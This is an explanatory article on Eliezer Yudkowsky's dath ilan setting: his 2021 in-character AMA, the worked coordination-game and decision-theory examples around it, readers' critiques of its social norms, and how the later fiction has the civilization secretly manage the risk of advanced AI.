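# Eliezer Yudkowsky's dath ilan AMA and the fiction that followed

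## What is dath ilan, and how did the AMA come about?

In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, introduced dath ilan, an invented parallel Earth whose people are far better than ours at acting together. Its technology is about level with Earth's or slightly behind. Yudkowsky and Ravid call it a more practical and realistic kind of economist's paradise in *Dath Ilan*, the setting's reference page on the discussion site LessWrong. Its people are called dath ilani, and the lowercase spelling is deliberate, according to the *dath ilan* page on Glowfic Wiki, a reference site for collaborative forum fiction. On 1 April 2021 Yudkowsky held an AMA ("ask me anything", an online question-and-answer session open to anyone) on Facebook and answered in character as a native of dath ilan. LessWrong then published a selection of the exchange under the title "I'm from a parallel Earth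 with much higher coordination: AMA".

EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists him as a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He is best known for arguing that AI much more capable than people could wipe them out. The problem is partly one of coordination, because a laboratory that stops on its own puts itself at a disadvantage while others carry on, and the danger stays roughly the same. Dath ilan is his picture of a civilization that handles such problems. In October 2013, five months before he first wrote about it, he met some critics of MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the transcript of that meeting, shows that he started from the view that civilization did not seem to be handling AI.

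### Two games

A coordination problem is a situation in which people would all be better off acting together, but no one gains by moving alone. Game theorists call the stuck state a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be good, and a group can stay in a bad one for decades even when a good one is available.

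Suppose three companies each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to invest 10 in a venture. If all three invest, each gets 30 back, for a profit of 20. Otherwise, any company that invested loses its money. The numbers here and in the section's other games are illustrative. Nobody investing and everybody investing are both Nash equilibria, because a company that invests alone loses 10 and a company that pulls out when the others invest gives up a profit of 20. The other cases are unstable, since a lone investor would rather keep its 10, and if two companies invest, the third gains 20 by joining them.

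Which equilibrium the companies reach depends on what they believe about each other. Investing pays on average when the chance that both of the others invest is above one third, since a one-in-three chance of 30 is worth the 10 it costs. If the others decide independently, each has to be more than about 58% likely to invest. With ten parties, each of the others has to be about 89% likely to invest, and with a hundred, about 99%. So a large group can fail even when nearly everyone is willing. The group can succeed without anyone becoming less selfish, but the parties need to see the good equilibrium and have grounds for thinking that the others see it too.

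The prisoner's dilemma is a harder game. Two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 20 each, and if both defect they get 5 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 30 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other party does (30 against 20, or 5 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Trust doesn't help, because a party that is certain the other will cooperate has the most to gain by defecting. The usual remedies change the game, for instance by adding an enforceable contract with a penalty above 10 for defecting, or by having the parties deal with each other repeatedly, so that one who defects now loses the other's cooperation later.

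Yudkowsky built a further answer into dath ilan. Under functional decision theory, which he developed with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. An agent whose opponent reasons in the same way therefore cannot defect while the opponent cooperates. If a player thinks that, because of this shared reasoning, the other's choice will match its own with probability q, cooperating is worth 20q and defecting 5q + 30(1 − q), so cooperating is better once q passes two thirds. Causal decision theorists reply that one player's choice does not affect the other's, however alike they are, so defecting still adds 10 or 5 to a player's payoff. Yudkowsky and Ravid list functional decision theory as the standard theory in dath ilan. In the setting, a shared education therefore gives people grounds for expecting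 each other to invest in the first game and makes them similar enough as reasoners to cooperate in the second.

A laboratory racing to build powerful AI is in the investment game if it would gladly stop when its rivals did, but in the prisoner's dilemma if it would rather keep going while they stop. In the second case, reassuring it that its rivals will stop only makes matters worse.

### Cars, autopilots and tunnels

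Traffic is the standard example of how dath ilan gets out of a bad equilibrium. A reading from Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches that grew up among LessWrong's readers, starts with why Earth was so slow to adopt electric cars. Batteries with a 200-mile range are expensive, and people buying a car want one that can manage the occasional 200-mile trip. With a shared fleet, riders could use short-range cars every day and summon a long-range one when they need it, but the fleet would have to drive itself. Self-driving is hard on open streets, where pedestrians and deer wander into the road. It is much easier in closed tunnels, and according to the reading, Earth could have managed it there in the early 2000s, if not before. But petrol cars would fill the tunnels with fumes unless someone paid for a big ventilation system. Earth was stuck because electric cars needed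 self-driving, self-driving needed tunnels, and tunnels needed electric cars.

If the three players in the investment game are a car maker, an autopilot developer and a tunnel builder, the result is "nobody invests", because each would lose its stake by going first.

In dath ilan everyone learns about Nash equilibria at age nine. Children grow up seeing escape from the bad ones as a virtuous collective effort, and they cultivate a sense that they can each analyse such a problem correctly and do a share of the work. In the discussion around the AMA, this skill is called coordinacy, by analogy with literacy and numeracy. Once batteries and computers were good enough, the dath ilani built all three parts together, first in a test city and then everywhere.

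The test city probably deserves more credit than the reading gives it. Schooling can persuade people that others will invest, but it can't show them whether the finished system will return 30 or 8. If it returns 8, "nobody invests" was the right outcome and there was no coordination failure to fix. A trial in one city shows which return to expect, for a small fraction of the full investment. The reading doesn't include the cost of digging the tunnels, which a sceptical engineer would ask about first.

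A large company or a government is sometimes big enough to act as all three parties, which also breaks the circle. Technical progress can also remove the dependence. Electric cars have since spread on Earth thanks to cheaper and better batteries, and self-driving taxis carry passengers on ordinary streets. Neither needed new tunnels. The qualifier "Or didn't until recently" appears twice in the Solstice text. These developments weaken the suggestion that only a concerted effort could have produced such cars, but they don't refute the claim about delay, since a better-coordinated Earth might have had them sooner.

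Yudkowsky has also proposed a remedy for a similar problem that doesn't require people to have learned game theory at nine. In *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities*, an essay responding to a request from the startup investor Y Combinator for ideas about new cities, he considers how a new city could compete with San Francisco. Moving to a place with 1,000 potential employers is far less risky than moving to a place with 3, so workers and companies each wait for the other to move first. He proposes houses that a vehicle can lift off one standard foundation and set down on another. People could then relocate cheaply, and groups of friends or colleagues could move together. In the investment game, this would be like lowering the cost of joining, say from 10 to 3. A party would then need only a one-in-ten chance that both of the others will join.

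### From the confession to the AMA

Dath ilan first appeared in "My April Fools Day Confession", which Yudkowsky posted on Tumblr on 1 April 2014. The narrator says he is a man from another world who found himself in Yudkowsky's body, with Yudkowsky's memories alongside his own. He says he was average at home, and that he learned the ideas Yudkowsky is known for, such as his work on rationality and decision theory, there rather than inventing them. He also remarks on how little anyone at home said about advanced AI. The joke plays down Yudkowsky's originality at Earth's expense, implying that an ordinary dath ilani stands out here as an original thinker only because Earth's standards are low.

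Three years later Yudkowsky argued the point without the costume. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) asks when a person should expect an entire civilization to have left an obvious improvement undone. It gives three broad reasons why this happens:

- The people who make a decision may have little to gain from making it well.
- They may have no reliable way to learn what someone else already knows.
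- A system may be broken in several places at once, so that no single actor can improve it, although a coordinated move by everyone could reach a better stable state.

The third applies to the cars and tunnels. Some of the fiction remains in the book, in a long dialogue where a visitor from a better-run world keeps asking why Earth's hospitals and research funders behave as they do, and a cynical economist explains.

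The AMA took place on Facebook on 1 April 2021, where people asked Yudkowsky questions in comments and he replied as a dath ilani. The LessWrong version came later and opened by pointing readers to both the confession and the book. Yudkowsky and Ravid list two authors for the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky and Ben Pace, who helps run the site. The writer of the short note at the top refers to Yudkowsky in the third person and mentions having his permission to quote the discussion, so Pace evidently compiled the post and the answers are Yudkowsky's.

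Pace left out threads that were repetitive or unproductive, so a topic's absence from the published text is weak evidence that Yudkowsky hadn't thought about it. Someone may have asked about it in a thread that Pace cut.

The setting changed between 2014 and 2021, and afterwards. Yudkowsky and Ravid say that the AMA filled out the world and changed some of its backstory. Alignment Forum's *dath ilan*, a newer version of the same reference page, calls the 2014 account "later-retconned", meaning that Yudkowsky later changed what he had established. He developed the revised version mainly through later stories. Its premise is that the median person is Eliezer Yudkowsky. An average dath ilani who came to Earth as a child and read about Earth's existing decision theory would invent a better one unaided.

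This affects what Earth could learn from dath ilan. The confession's narrator is an ordinary man who had a very good education, which a country can copy. But if the typical dath ilani would come up with the curriculum independently, some of the coordination may be due to talent that no school can supply. The Solstice reading fits the earlier picture. It describes a world that stumbled into slightly better coordination than Earth's and then coordinated on improving further, with no dramatic point of divergence.

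### Joke, thought experiment or advice?

April Fools' Day is a tradition on LessWrong. The site's *April Fool's* page suggests thinking of it as "Notice Your Surprise" day, and lists a joke announcement that Pace published on the same date as the AMA. The April Fools' frame lets Yudkowsky describe a world in which everyone shares his training without defending the immodesty of the idea. He can report that a policy works, as a native would, without arguing about how to get there. And because his character is an average citizen, it is plausible that he doesn't know the details.

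Readers cannot tell from the text alone which parts of dath ilan Yudkowsky would recommend. Movable houses and self-driving fleets are both features of dath ilan, and he has also proposed both in earnest, but with more hedging. In *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities*, he says the open question about movable houses is whether they are too expensive. He says he is least sure of his prediction that small towns would scale better, and he expects the first rules for letting groups of friends settle together to work badly and the third version to be tolerable. A dath ilani expresses none of these doubts, because houses in dath ilan already move.

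Some readers have found the mixture confusing. In the comments on LessWrong's *dath ilan* page, one complains that Yudkowsky has written so much fiction that it gets mistaken for research. Another replies that people can just read the non-fiction, and points out that a logician wrote *Alice in Wonderland* without confusing anyone about his logic. The comparison is limited, since Lewis Carroll did not also publish proposals for running a country like Wonderland. Some of dath ilan's audience seriously takes the setting as encouragement. The Secular Solstice reading about cars and tunnels ends with the claim that Earth could be dath ilan, and Secular Solstice's *Solstice Then And Now*, a speech from a later year with coordination as its theme, again presents dath ilan as a world that coordinates better than ours.

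A rough test is whether Yudkowsky has argued for the same thing under his own name and stated its drawbacks. The cars and the houses pass. Dath ilan's land value tax more or less passes too, as the housing essay treats it as a good idea that movable houses would make easier to adopt. If he hasn't argued for a feature in this way, its appearance in dath ilan shows that he found it worth imagining, but it is hard to conclude much more.

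## What society do the answers describe, and do they explain how it works?

The dath ilani of the AMA teach children coordinacy alongside reading and arithmetic, and expect ordinary adults to know economics. They also have norms about art, sex and parenthood that several readers disliked. Yudkowsky explains how some of these arrangements work, but for others he gives only the result.

### Jobs, schools and taxes

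Yudkowsky's most detailed answer is about credentials. It appears in the discussion of *What topics are on Dath Ilan's civics exam*, a question that the users jimrandomh and hamnox put to LessWrong. The thread credits the passage to Yudkowsky without naming the AMA, though the layout matches the AMA's answers. On Earth, many employers ask for a degree and many occupations require a licence. Yudkowsky argues that when a job requires something scarce or hard to get, applicants can use up everything they would gain from the job in meeting the requirement, even if it is worth much less to the employer.

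If a job is worth 200,000 more to a worker over a career than the next best job, the worker will pay up to that much, in fees and lost wages, for a degree that qualifies them for it. If the degree costs 150,000 and makes the worker 20,000 more productive, each hire wastes 130,000. Competition for places adds to the waste. A hundred people competing for ten such jobs might each spend 20,000 on their chances, which would use up the entire 2 million in extra value that the jobs offer them.

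No applicant can fix this alone, because anyone who skips the degree loses the job to someone who has it. In dath ilan the Very Serious People, the senior figures who watch for civilizational problems, would recognise college and occupational licensing as a sickness and move against them early. Acting early makes sense because once most able people have degrees, an employer who stops asking for them attracts the applicants who couldn't get one. At the start that penalty is small. But employers like screening that applicants pay for, and Yudkowsky doesn't say what the Very Serious People would do to an employer who asks for degrees anyway.

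Dath ilan also needs a way to identify its serious people. A participant in the exam thread wanted a test that could do this without becoming a requirement for every job, the way the American high school diploma accidentally did. Another doubted that dath ilan would have a category of "serious people", since it sounded more like status than getting things done.

The questioners invented the exam. They imagine tests with much more economics and less trigonometry and literature, with topics chosen by a cost-benefit analysis that counts benefits to other people. Readers' suggestions give some idea of what coordinacy lessons might contain. One suggestion is to ask what adding a second queue does to a system. Another is to give pupils a set of charts and arguments and have them find the flaws and name the unjustified conclusion that the arguers were pushing. A defender of trigonometry wanted people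 to understand cycles that nobody directs, such as one generation avoiding heroin after watching its aunts and uncles suffer, and the next trying it because its own aunts and uncles lived clean lives. A defender of literature argued that common legends keep trust and coordination high. This argument is better than it may look, because the investment game depends on what each party expects of the others, and shared stories are one source of those expectations.

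Coordinacy is much less useful to a child whose classmates don't have it, so adopting the curriculum is itself a coordination problem. The AMA's natives grew up after somebody had solved it.

The evidence about taxes comes from the setting's reference page, not the AMA. Yudkowsky and Ravid say that dath ilan taxes land value, positional goods, status goods and marketing, but not income. They also say that people hold shares instead of using a bank, and that fractions of the shares sell automatically whenever the owner buys something. The page gives no reasons, but textbook economics offers some for the taxes. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, while taxing income can discourage work. People value positional goods for having more or better ones than others do, so if everyone spends less on them, nobody's rank changes.

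The marketing tax shows how such a policy can get people out of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each make a profit of 50, and an advertising campaign costs 10 and takes 15 of profit from the rival. A firm that advertises makes 55 instead of 50 if its rival doesn't advertise, and 40 instead of 35 if its rival does. Both therefore advertise and end up with 40. A 60% tax raises the price of a campaign to 16. Advertising now leaves a firm with 49 instead of 50, or 34 instead of 35, so both firms stop, and neither needs to know game theory to do so. The tax would also discourage advertisements that tell customers something useful, but many of the AMA's critics wanted this sort of explanation of how a policy works.

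Dath ilan also leaves more room for experiments. One reader says it has more global guardrails than Earth but invests more in trying things, while Earth has few guardrails and many arbitrary rules about what people may sell. Another comment contrasts being free to do anything "provided you don't learn anything or produce wealth", which is presumably Earth's rule, with being free to do anything provided you do learn something or produce wealth. On Earth, people can change their own diets at will, but a university researcher who wants to change fifty volunteers' diets and publish the results needs an ethics board's approval. The discussion offers little explanation of how dath ilan keeps its guardrails from interfering with this freedom.

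### Art, children and exile

Several of the norms concern superstimuli, artificial things that appeal to people more strongly than anything natural does. The dath ilani worry that someone used to idealized bodies and worlds will find real ones disappointing. Dath ilan has strong norms against pornography and discourages "hyperidealized" art. Yudkowsky says in the AMA that the dath ilani avoid offering readers imaginary worlds nicer than the real one. A respectable fantasy novel there usually gives its hero a handicap and an awful place to reform.

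One reader replied, "Wait a minute", presumably because that is also the story of a dath ilani stranded on Earth. The norm applies awkwardly to the AMA itself, which shows readers on Earth a world designed to be more attractive than theirs.

One commenter had been interested in dath ilan as a vague social model until the discussion changed their mind. They loved hyperidealized art and expected to be miserable there. Another reader replied that such art would be rarer but not banned, and that much better artists would make it. Someone who noticed a preference for it could see a psychologist, who would probably tell them that the stronger material would do them no harm. This reply is a reader's guess about dath ilan, though a sensible one.

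Another norm discourages unhappy people from having children, presumably because misery runs in families, through genes or upbringing. The AMA's critics disliked it on both practical and moral grounds.

Dath ilan also has a place of exile, on the landmass that corresponds to our Japan. Readers compared it to Australia, where Britain once sent convicts. Exile gives a society a way to deal with people who won't keep its rules without locking them up, which affects whether its other norms could work.

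### Can norms do this without force?

The sharpest critic of the norms said that a pornography ban is unworkable as long as people have paper, let alone computers. The critic also predicted that people would ignore the norm on having children and have them anyway. Since those who respected it would drop out of the gene pool, the critic argued, only "totalitarian violence" could maintain it.

The evolutionary part of this is right about the direction of change, but the change would be slow. Suppose that the norm applies to the unhappiest 10% of people, that children always inherit their parents' attitude to it, and that unhappy people who obey it have no children while everyone else has the same number. Obedient people would then have 10% fewer children on average than defiant ones. If there were nine obedient people for every defiant one at the start, the two groups would become equal in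 size after about 21 generations, or roughly five centuries. In reality, children adopt their parents' attitudes much less reliably, and dath ilan's schools would teach the norm to the children of defiant parents too, so the change would be even slower.

One commenter argued that culture can enforce both norms. They suggested that many Muslim countries kept pornography out fairly well until the internet arrived, and that people with severe disabilities often have no children because everyone around them assumes they won't. They conceded that neither case was very ethical. Another commenter asked for a citation and suspected that the countries had only hidden their pornography well enough for officials to pretend it wasn't there. Someone replied sarcastically that all societies must then be identical apart from what officials pretend.

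Nobody in the exchange gave figures, but the two sides are arguing about different goals. Pornography can't be eliminated while people have paper, but making it scarce and slightly shameful may be enough to stop people from comparing their lives with it all day. The norm about children is harder to defend in this way, because a few people would have to give up something enormous, and social pressure strong enough to make them do it is a form of coercion even if the police aren't involved. In the later fiction, dath ilan pays some people to have more children, which avoids part of this problem.

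Another reader worried about the young, who are rebellious and would have no experience of superstimuli. The reader compared this to the Soviet Union in the 1980s, where young people were drawn to American music, drugs and Coca-Cola. Dath ilan has no foreign country to import from, at least in the version Yudkowsky and Ravid describe, where one civilization covers the planet. But smugglers wouldn't need a foreign country, and the exiles might provide one anyway.

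None of this applies to the investment game, where a company that pulls out while the others invest only hurts itself, so no one has to police it. Norms need enforcement when people can gain by breaking them, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### "We're just better at coordinating"

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, marking it as especially worth reading. On the list that Yudkowsky and Ravid keep, it has 173 points from readers' votes, more than most posts about dath ilan there. The curation notice praised its clever details and how well the answers fit together. The notice's writer had valued Yudkowsky's essay on movable houses for its techno-optimism and valued this post for "something like socio-optimism". The writer thought coordination was one of our biggest bottlenecks and found a detailed sketch of a world that teaches it to children compelling.

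A critic found the same answers frustrating. When asked how dath ilan avoids some problem, Yudkowsky often replied that its people are good at economics or coordination, so the problem never arises, or that everyone would notice and fix it if it did. The critic thought that these problems still exist because they are hard, so such replies came close to bragging. The critic would have preferred him to say "I have no idea how".

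"Everyone would notice and fix it" partly explains how the investment game would be solved, since only doubt about the others keeps the companies from investing. Noticing a prisoner's dilemma doesn't solve it, because the two advertisers may understand their situation perfectly and still advertise.

Even noticing a problem takes skill. A commenter who had read a lot of nutrition research said that the belief that malnutrition doesn't exist persists because most people can't recognise it, though anyone who knows the signs can see extensive damage among the beggars downtown. A population that learned to spot bad equilibria might likewise see problems that people on Earth miss. This makes Yudkowsky's answer less empty, but it doesn't explain how the problems would be fixed.

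One reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that describing the results of a complex system is easier than designing it, and that Earth's clumsy institutions survive partly because they resist cheating. An apparent improvement, such as replacing juries with expert detectives, could fail because the detectives would never find out for certain who was guilty, so they could learn to convict on weak evidence and never unlearn it. If it took smarter people or machines to design something better, the rest of us would have to trust them not to rig it. This argument excuses Yudkowsky for not having a blueprint, but it also gives a reason to think that a society of attractive reforms would break in ways its inventor hadn't foreseen. Other readers suggested looking for the missing detail in the later stories.

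Some mechanisms were available even in 2021. A reader who wanted a whole genre of fiction like dath ilan proposed imagining how much worse Earth would be without ordinary insurance contracts, and then how much better it might be with inventions it hardly uses. One example was the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser collects pledges for a project and, if too few people pledge, returns the money with a bonus. If the three companies in the investment game were offered such a contract with a bonus of 1, a company that pledged would gain 20 if the others did too and 1 if they didn't. Each company would do better by pledging whatever the others did, so it could sign without knowing anything about them. An organiser with enough money to cover the bonuses could therefore replace a good deal of coordinacy.

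### Smarter people in the same roles

The objection about incentives starts from the idea that dath ilan is a thought experiment in which everyone is as intelligent as Yudkowsky. The reader who made it argues that Earth's problem is "Moloch", LessWrong's name for competition that drives everyone to an outcome none of them wants, rather than stupidity. The reader's example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks that medicines are safe and effective before approving them in the United States. Smarter FDA staff would let fewer errors through, but the drug companies would have smarter staff too, who would make fewer obvious mistakes and hide their lies better, so patients would be no better off.

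Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of killing 500 people before doctors notice. Another year of trials would show whether it does. Waiting that year would prevent 25 deaths on average, but 1,000 people the drug would have saved would die. An official who takes the blame for the 500 deaths but not for the 1,000 will wait. A more intelligent official in the same position will estimate the 5% more precisely and also wait.

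The reply in the thread was that an intelligent public changes the official's position, because nobody could persuade such people that slow approvals protect them. Housing authorities couldn't persuade them to accept affordable-housing requirements, because they would understand supply and demand, and doctors and morticians couldn't put them off cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Another reader thought that most of Moloch would go away if average citizens understood things like confirmation bias, basic economics and the prisoner's dilemma. The exchange ended with a partial concession that this might be correct, and regret that evolution hadn't made people smart enough. There was also a warning that Earth may work as well as it does partly because regulators get tired and police officers forget some of the laws, and that cleverer enforcers would have fewer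 of these lapses.

The reply works for the drug official. If voters count the 1,000 deaths, the official's incentives change and so does the decision. It works less well where people already understand that they are losing but no one has enough to gain by acting. For example, a rule might cost each of 100 million people $1 and give one industry $50 million. If writing to a legislator takes time and effort worth $2, even a citizen who understands the rule perfectly would be giving that up for a tiny chance of saving $1, while the industry can spend millions defending the rule. Economic literacy protects citizens from being fooled, but each still has a reason to leave the work to others.

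### Cooperation among people who reason alike

Functional decision theory could fill this gap, because it has an agent choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. A citizen of dath ilan could roll a hundred-sided die and write the letter only if it lands on 1. This policy costs each person 0.02 on average, and if all 100 million reason alike, the legislators get about a million letters. A causal decision theorist would still consider the policy a waste of effort.

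The theory can favour cooperation even when only part of the population runs the common procedure. The earlier prisoner's dilemma gives each player 20 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 30 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose that a share p of the population runs the procedure and the rest always defect. If the procedure's output is "cooperate", those who run it get 20 when they meet each other and nothing otherwise, or 20p on average. If its output is "defect", everyone gets 5. Cooperating is therefore better for those who run the procedure when p is more than one quarter.

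But defectors do even better than cooperators, whatever fraction p of people cooperate. Defectors average 5 + 25p, while cooperators average 20p. If nine people in ten cooperate, a defector averages 27.5 and a cooperator 18. Anyone who compares results will be tempted to switch, and a talented free rider could learn the theory at school, recite it and then defect.

Cooperators need to recognise such people and defect against them. If p is nine tenths and cooperators make no false accusations, they come out ahead once they spot more than about 41% of the defectors they meet. That isn't hard in a small town where people know one another. Exile also serves a purpose here, since sending persistent defectors away keeps p high. Neither the AMA nor the reference page explains this connection, but without something like it, cheats could exploit people who share a decision theory.

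Resistance to threats depends on other people in a similar way. In *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, a LessWrong reader discusses a scene from *planecrash*, one of the later stories, where a dath ilani called Keltham argues that a person should fight a robber who threatens to break their arm unless they hand over their shoes. Although a broken arm is worse than losing a pair of shoes, robbers who know that everyone fights have no reason to make the threat. If a robber gains 10 from the shoes and loses 20 from a fight, he benefits from making threats only when victims give in more than two thirds of the time. The reader thinks that dath ilan's Very Serious People worked to engineer a society where refusing is the better choice, and that Keltham fails to see how the situation changes elsewhere, where robbers expect obedience and a lone person who refuses just gets a broken arm.

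### A world of people like the author

One commenter had expected a world where everyone was an economist but instead found "The world if everyone agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky about everything". Another thought that Yudkowsky tends to treat his own preferences as universal. Going along with the joke that Yudkowsky grew up in dath ilan, someone replied that he would naturally have typical dath ilani preferences. Under the later premise that the median dath ilani is Yudkowsky, the society more or less does reflect his own views.

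The objection that everyone in dath ilan thinks the same way applies much more to some features than to others. Yudkowsky's analysis of credentials would hold in a society of people with quite different tastes, and so would the marketing tax. The norms about art depend on people sharing his view of what superstimuli do to them. In the investment game, the parties need to agree only on the facts and on what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, thinking alike is itself the reason cooperation works. A country whose citizens reason in many different ways would have to rely more on contracts, taxes and courts.

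A later commenter on the post says they have got a lot of use from asking people what world would have produced them as its median person, both to get to know them and to examine their own values. The commenter prefers this to "In My Culture", a similar exercise by Duncan Sabien, because it forces a person to think about how a whole society would function. The question may flatter people somewhat, since a planet of one's own copies has no one with different tastes to accommodate. But anyone who takes it seriously also has to work out who would do the jobs that the median person would hate, such as collecting the rubbish.

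## How does dath ilan deal with the danger of AI?

In the later fiction, dath ilan hides the danger of advanced AI from nearly everyone, holds back its computer industry and runs a huge secret project to work on the problem. Earlier, in 2014 and in the AMA, Yudkowsky's narrator only guesses that something like this is happening. The danger comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. "Alignment" is researchers' term for the problem of making such a system pursue what its makers or humanity actually want.

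### Clues in the confession and the AMA

The narrator of the 2014 confession never heard anyone in dath ilan discuss advanced AI, nanotechnology or engineered viruses. Once on Earth, he finds this suspicious. Dath ilan's "serious people" had enough imagination to think of such things, so he infers that they had considered the risks and decided that public discussion wouldn't help. He also remembers that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips if the serious people had thought it wise.

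A related subject, the decision theory of agents that can modify themselves, did get a surprising amount of publicity. The narrator thinks dath ilan's AI developers were relying on this theory and wanted as many people as possible to check it. That would be a clever way to get outside review for a secret project, because a mathematician can find a flaw in a proof without knowing what the proof is for. But outside reviewers couldn't tell whether a correct theorem described the machine the developers were building.

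When Emielle Potgieter asked in the AMA what the parallel Earth's biggest problem was, Yudkowsky answered that he would assume the Senior Very Serious People saw AGI as a big one. He gave the same two clues, the silence and the slow progress in computing, and added a third. His schooling had prepared him to draw many correct conclusions about AGI as soon as somebody on Earth mentioned it. Dath ilan's teachers say the lessons are about hypothetical aliens and economies that go wrong, but pupils learn a lot about orthogonality and Goodhart's curse from them.

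Orthogonality is the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant alien need not want anything that people would recognise as good. Goodhart's curse is that the harder someone searches for whatever scores best on an imperfect measure, the more likely they are to choose something the measure has overrated. Suppose a measure correctly scores nearly all plans between 0 and 10, but mistakenly gives 100 to one harmful plan in 10,000. A person who picks the best-scoring of ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful one, while a machine that compares 100,000 will almost certainly choose one. Lessons about aliens and economics could teach both ideas without mentioning computers.

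Each clue could have an innocent explanation. For instance, Yudkowsky and Ravid give dath ilan only a billion people in the later version of the setting, and a world with fewer engineers and customers might improve its chips more slowly anyway. Until the stories appeared, readers had only an ordinary citizen's guess.

### The Keepers and the secret project

The stories introduce the Keepers, an order whose members train in reasoning much more rigorously than other people and act as a counterweight to Governance, the world government. The Keepers handle infohazards, true information that can cause harm if it spreads. In Yudkowsky and Ravid's account, the dath ilani equivalent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers before she told Governance.

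Dath ilan handled AGI the same way. A few generations before the time of Thellim, a dath ilani character in one of the stories, the highest Keeper called a secret meeting with the Nine Legislators at the top of Governance. They then summoned the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency session. The highest Keeper told the Representatives that the universe was more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization would have to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

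She wanted several major technologies slowed or halted, backed by far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered before. About a fifth of the world's smart people, including future generations, would appear to burn out or retire but would really join a secret project. She didn't give the Representatives her reasons. Explaining them would have added to the risk, because Civilization hadn't yet set up ways to stop the information from spreading.

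The highest Keeper then killed herself and destroyed her own brain, so that nobody could preserve her for later revival. According to the narration, the sensible response to a leader who kills herself to gain credibility is to ignore the act, since rewarding it would give later leaders a reason to copy her. But the Representatives took her proposal more seriously and adopted it. One reader thought this violated the decision theory that every dath ilani child learns.

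Another reader replied that people trust Keepers to be sane, which makes such a death strong evidence. Suppose a Keeper would do this in one of every 100 cases where the threat was real, but in only one of every 100,000 where it wasn't. A Representative who had thought the threat 5% likely should now think it about 98% likely. But the evidence is this strong only while Keepers don't expect such deaths to sway a vote, so the Representatives could safely be persuaded this way at most once.

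The Keepers also influence policy through prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices can be read as probabilities. Dath ilan has markets on whether voters will later call a policy a bad idea. The Keepers sometimes bet against a policy without explaining why, and Civilization then mostly drops it. Keltham's example is a proposal to teach average children more computer science. He doesn't know what the Keepers fear, and he concedes that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization this way.

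The market might not expose the Keepers, either. Markets of this kind usually refund traders if nobody adopts the policy. So when the Keepers block a policy, nobody finds out from the market whether they were right, and their reputation has to rest on the policies that went ahead.

### Why hide all of history?

Dath ilan has also hidden its old books and mothballed its old cities, so that almost nobody knows any history. The 2014 confession does not mention this. Glowfic Wiki describes the operation as hugely expensive and the reasons for it as secret. Concealing recent history makes some sense, because records of early computers would show how quickly they can improve, but that doesn't seem to explain hiding the Bronze Age.

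In Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, fan fiction outside the official setting, a former cheese inspector called Vellam tells a Keeper that hiding the century or two before the computer would be enough to conceal the idea of thinking machines. He points out that self-driving cars are a much bigger hint than the order in which people invented fire and agriculture. When the Keeper mentions other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, Vellam asks whether those began with the invention of writing. In the story, the Keepers are really hiding magic and superintelligent aliens, with whom people used to make deals.

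The missing history is useful to Yudkowsky as a storyteller because, as he and Ravid note, dath ilani who land in a badly run world have little prior idea of what such a society looks like and must learn from experience. The gap also covers more than the schooling described in the AMA would suggest. The AMA's native had at least learned the principles, even if nobody told him what they were for, but Keltham knows no standard speculations about hypothetical superagents and wonders why, when so many people could have come up with them.

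### The 97% forecast

In 2022 Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, compiled passages about AI from the confession, the AMA and the stories, and concluded that dath ilan has at least a 97% chance of solving alignment. The number comes from a conversation about death, in which dath ilan's prediction markets give a 97% chance that cryopreserved people will eventually be revived. Dath ilan cryopreserves almost everyone who dies, and only about a hundred people a year die for good.

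The speaker calls this a ridiculous level of confidence about the far future, like making thirty such forecasts and getting only one wrong. He stresses that it is the final probability of revival, after allowing for everything that could go wrong. If there are five independent hurdles and dath ilan has the same chance of clearing each, that chance must be about 99.4% to reach 97% overall. If it has only a 98% chance at one of them, it needs about 99.7% at each of the other four. If revival is a century away, the combined risk of every disaster that could destroy the preserved has to stay below about 1 in 3,300 a year, even if the technology is certain to work.

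Some of Kwa's readers thought no civilization could be so sure. One imagined a political movement that wanted to bring back true death as a punishment, and pointed out that for a thousand separate threats to total 3%, each could average only a 0.003% chance. Another replied with estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which put the risk over a thousand years at about 1 in 1,000 for supervolcanoes and about 1 in 100,000 for asteroids and comets. Natural disasters would therefore account for little of the 3%. The risks from sabotage, politics and AI are harder to bound this way.

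The forecast is about revival, so drawing a conclusion about alignment from it requires further assumptions. If Civilization needs AGI to repair or reconstruct a frozen brain, and an unaligned AGI would destroy the frozen people along with everyone else, then revival can't be more likely than alignment. When Kwa asked him privately, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds.

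Critics replied that dath ilan might revive people without ever building an AGI. Let a be the chance of solving alignment, and r the chance of revival if dath ilan never solves it. Even if alignment guarantees revival, the total chance of revival is a + (1 − a)r. For this to reach 97%, a has to be at least (0.97 − r)/(1 − r):

| Chance of revival without alignment (r) | Lowest chance of alignment (a) |
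|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 97% | 0% |

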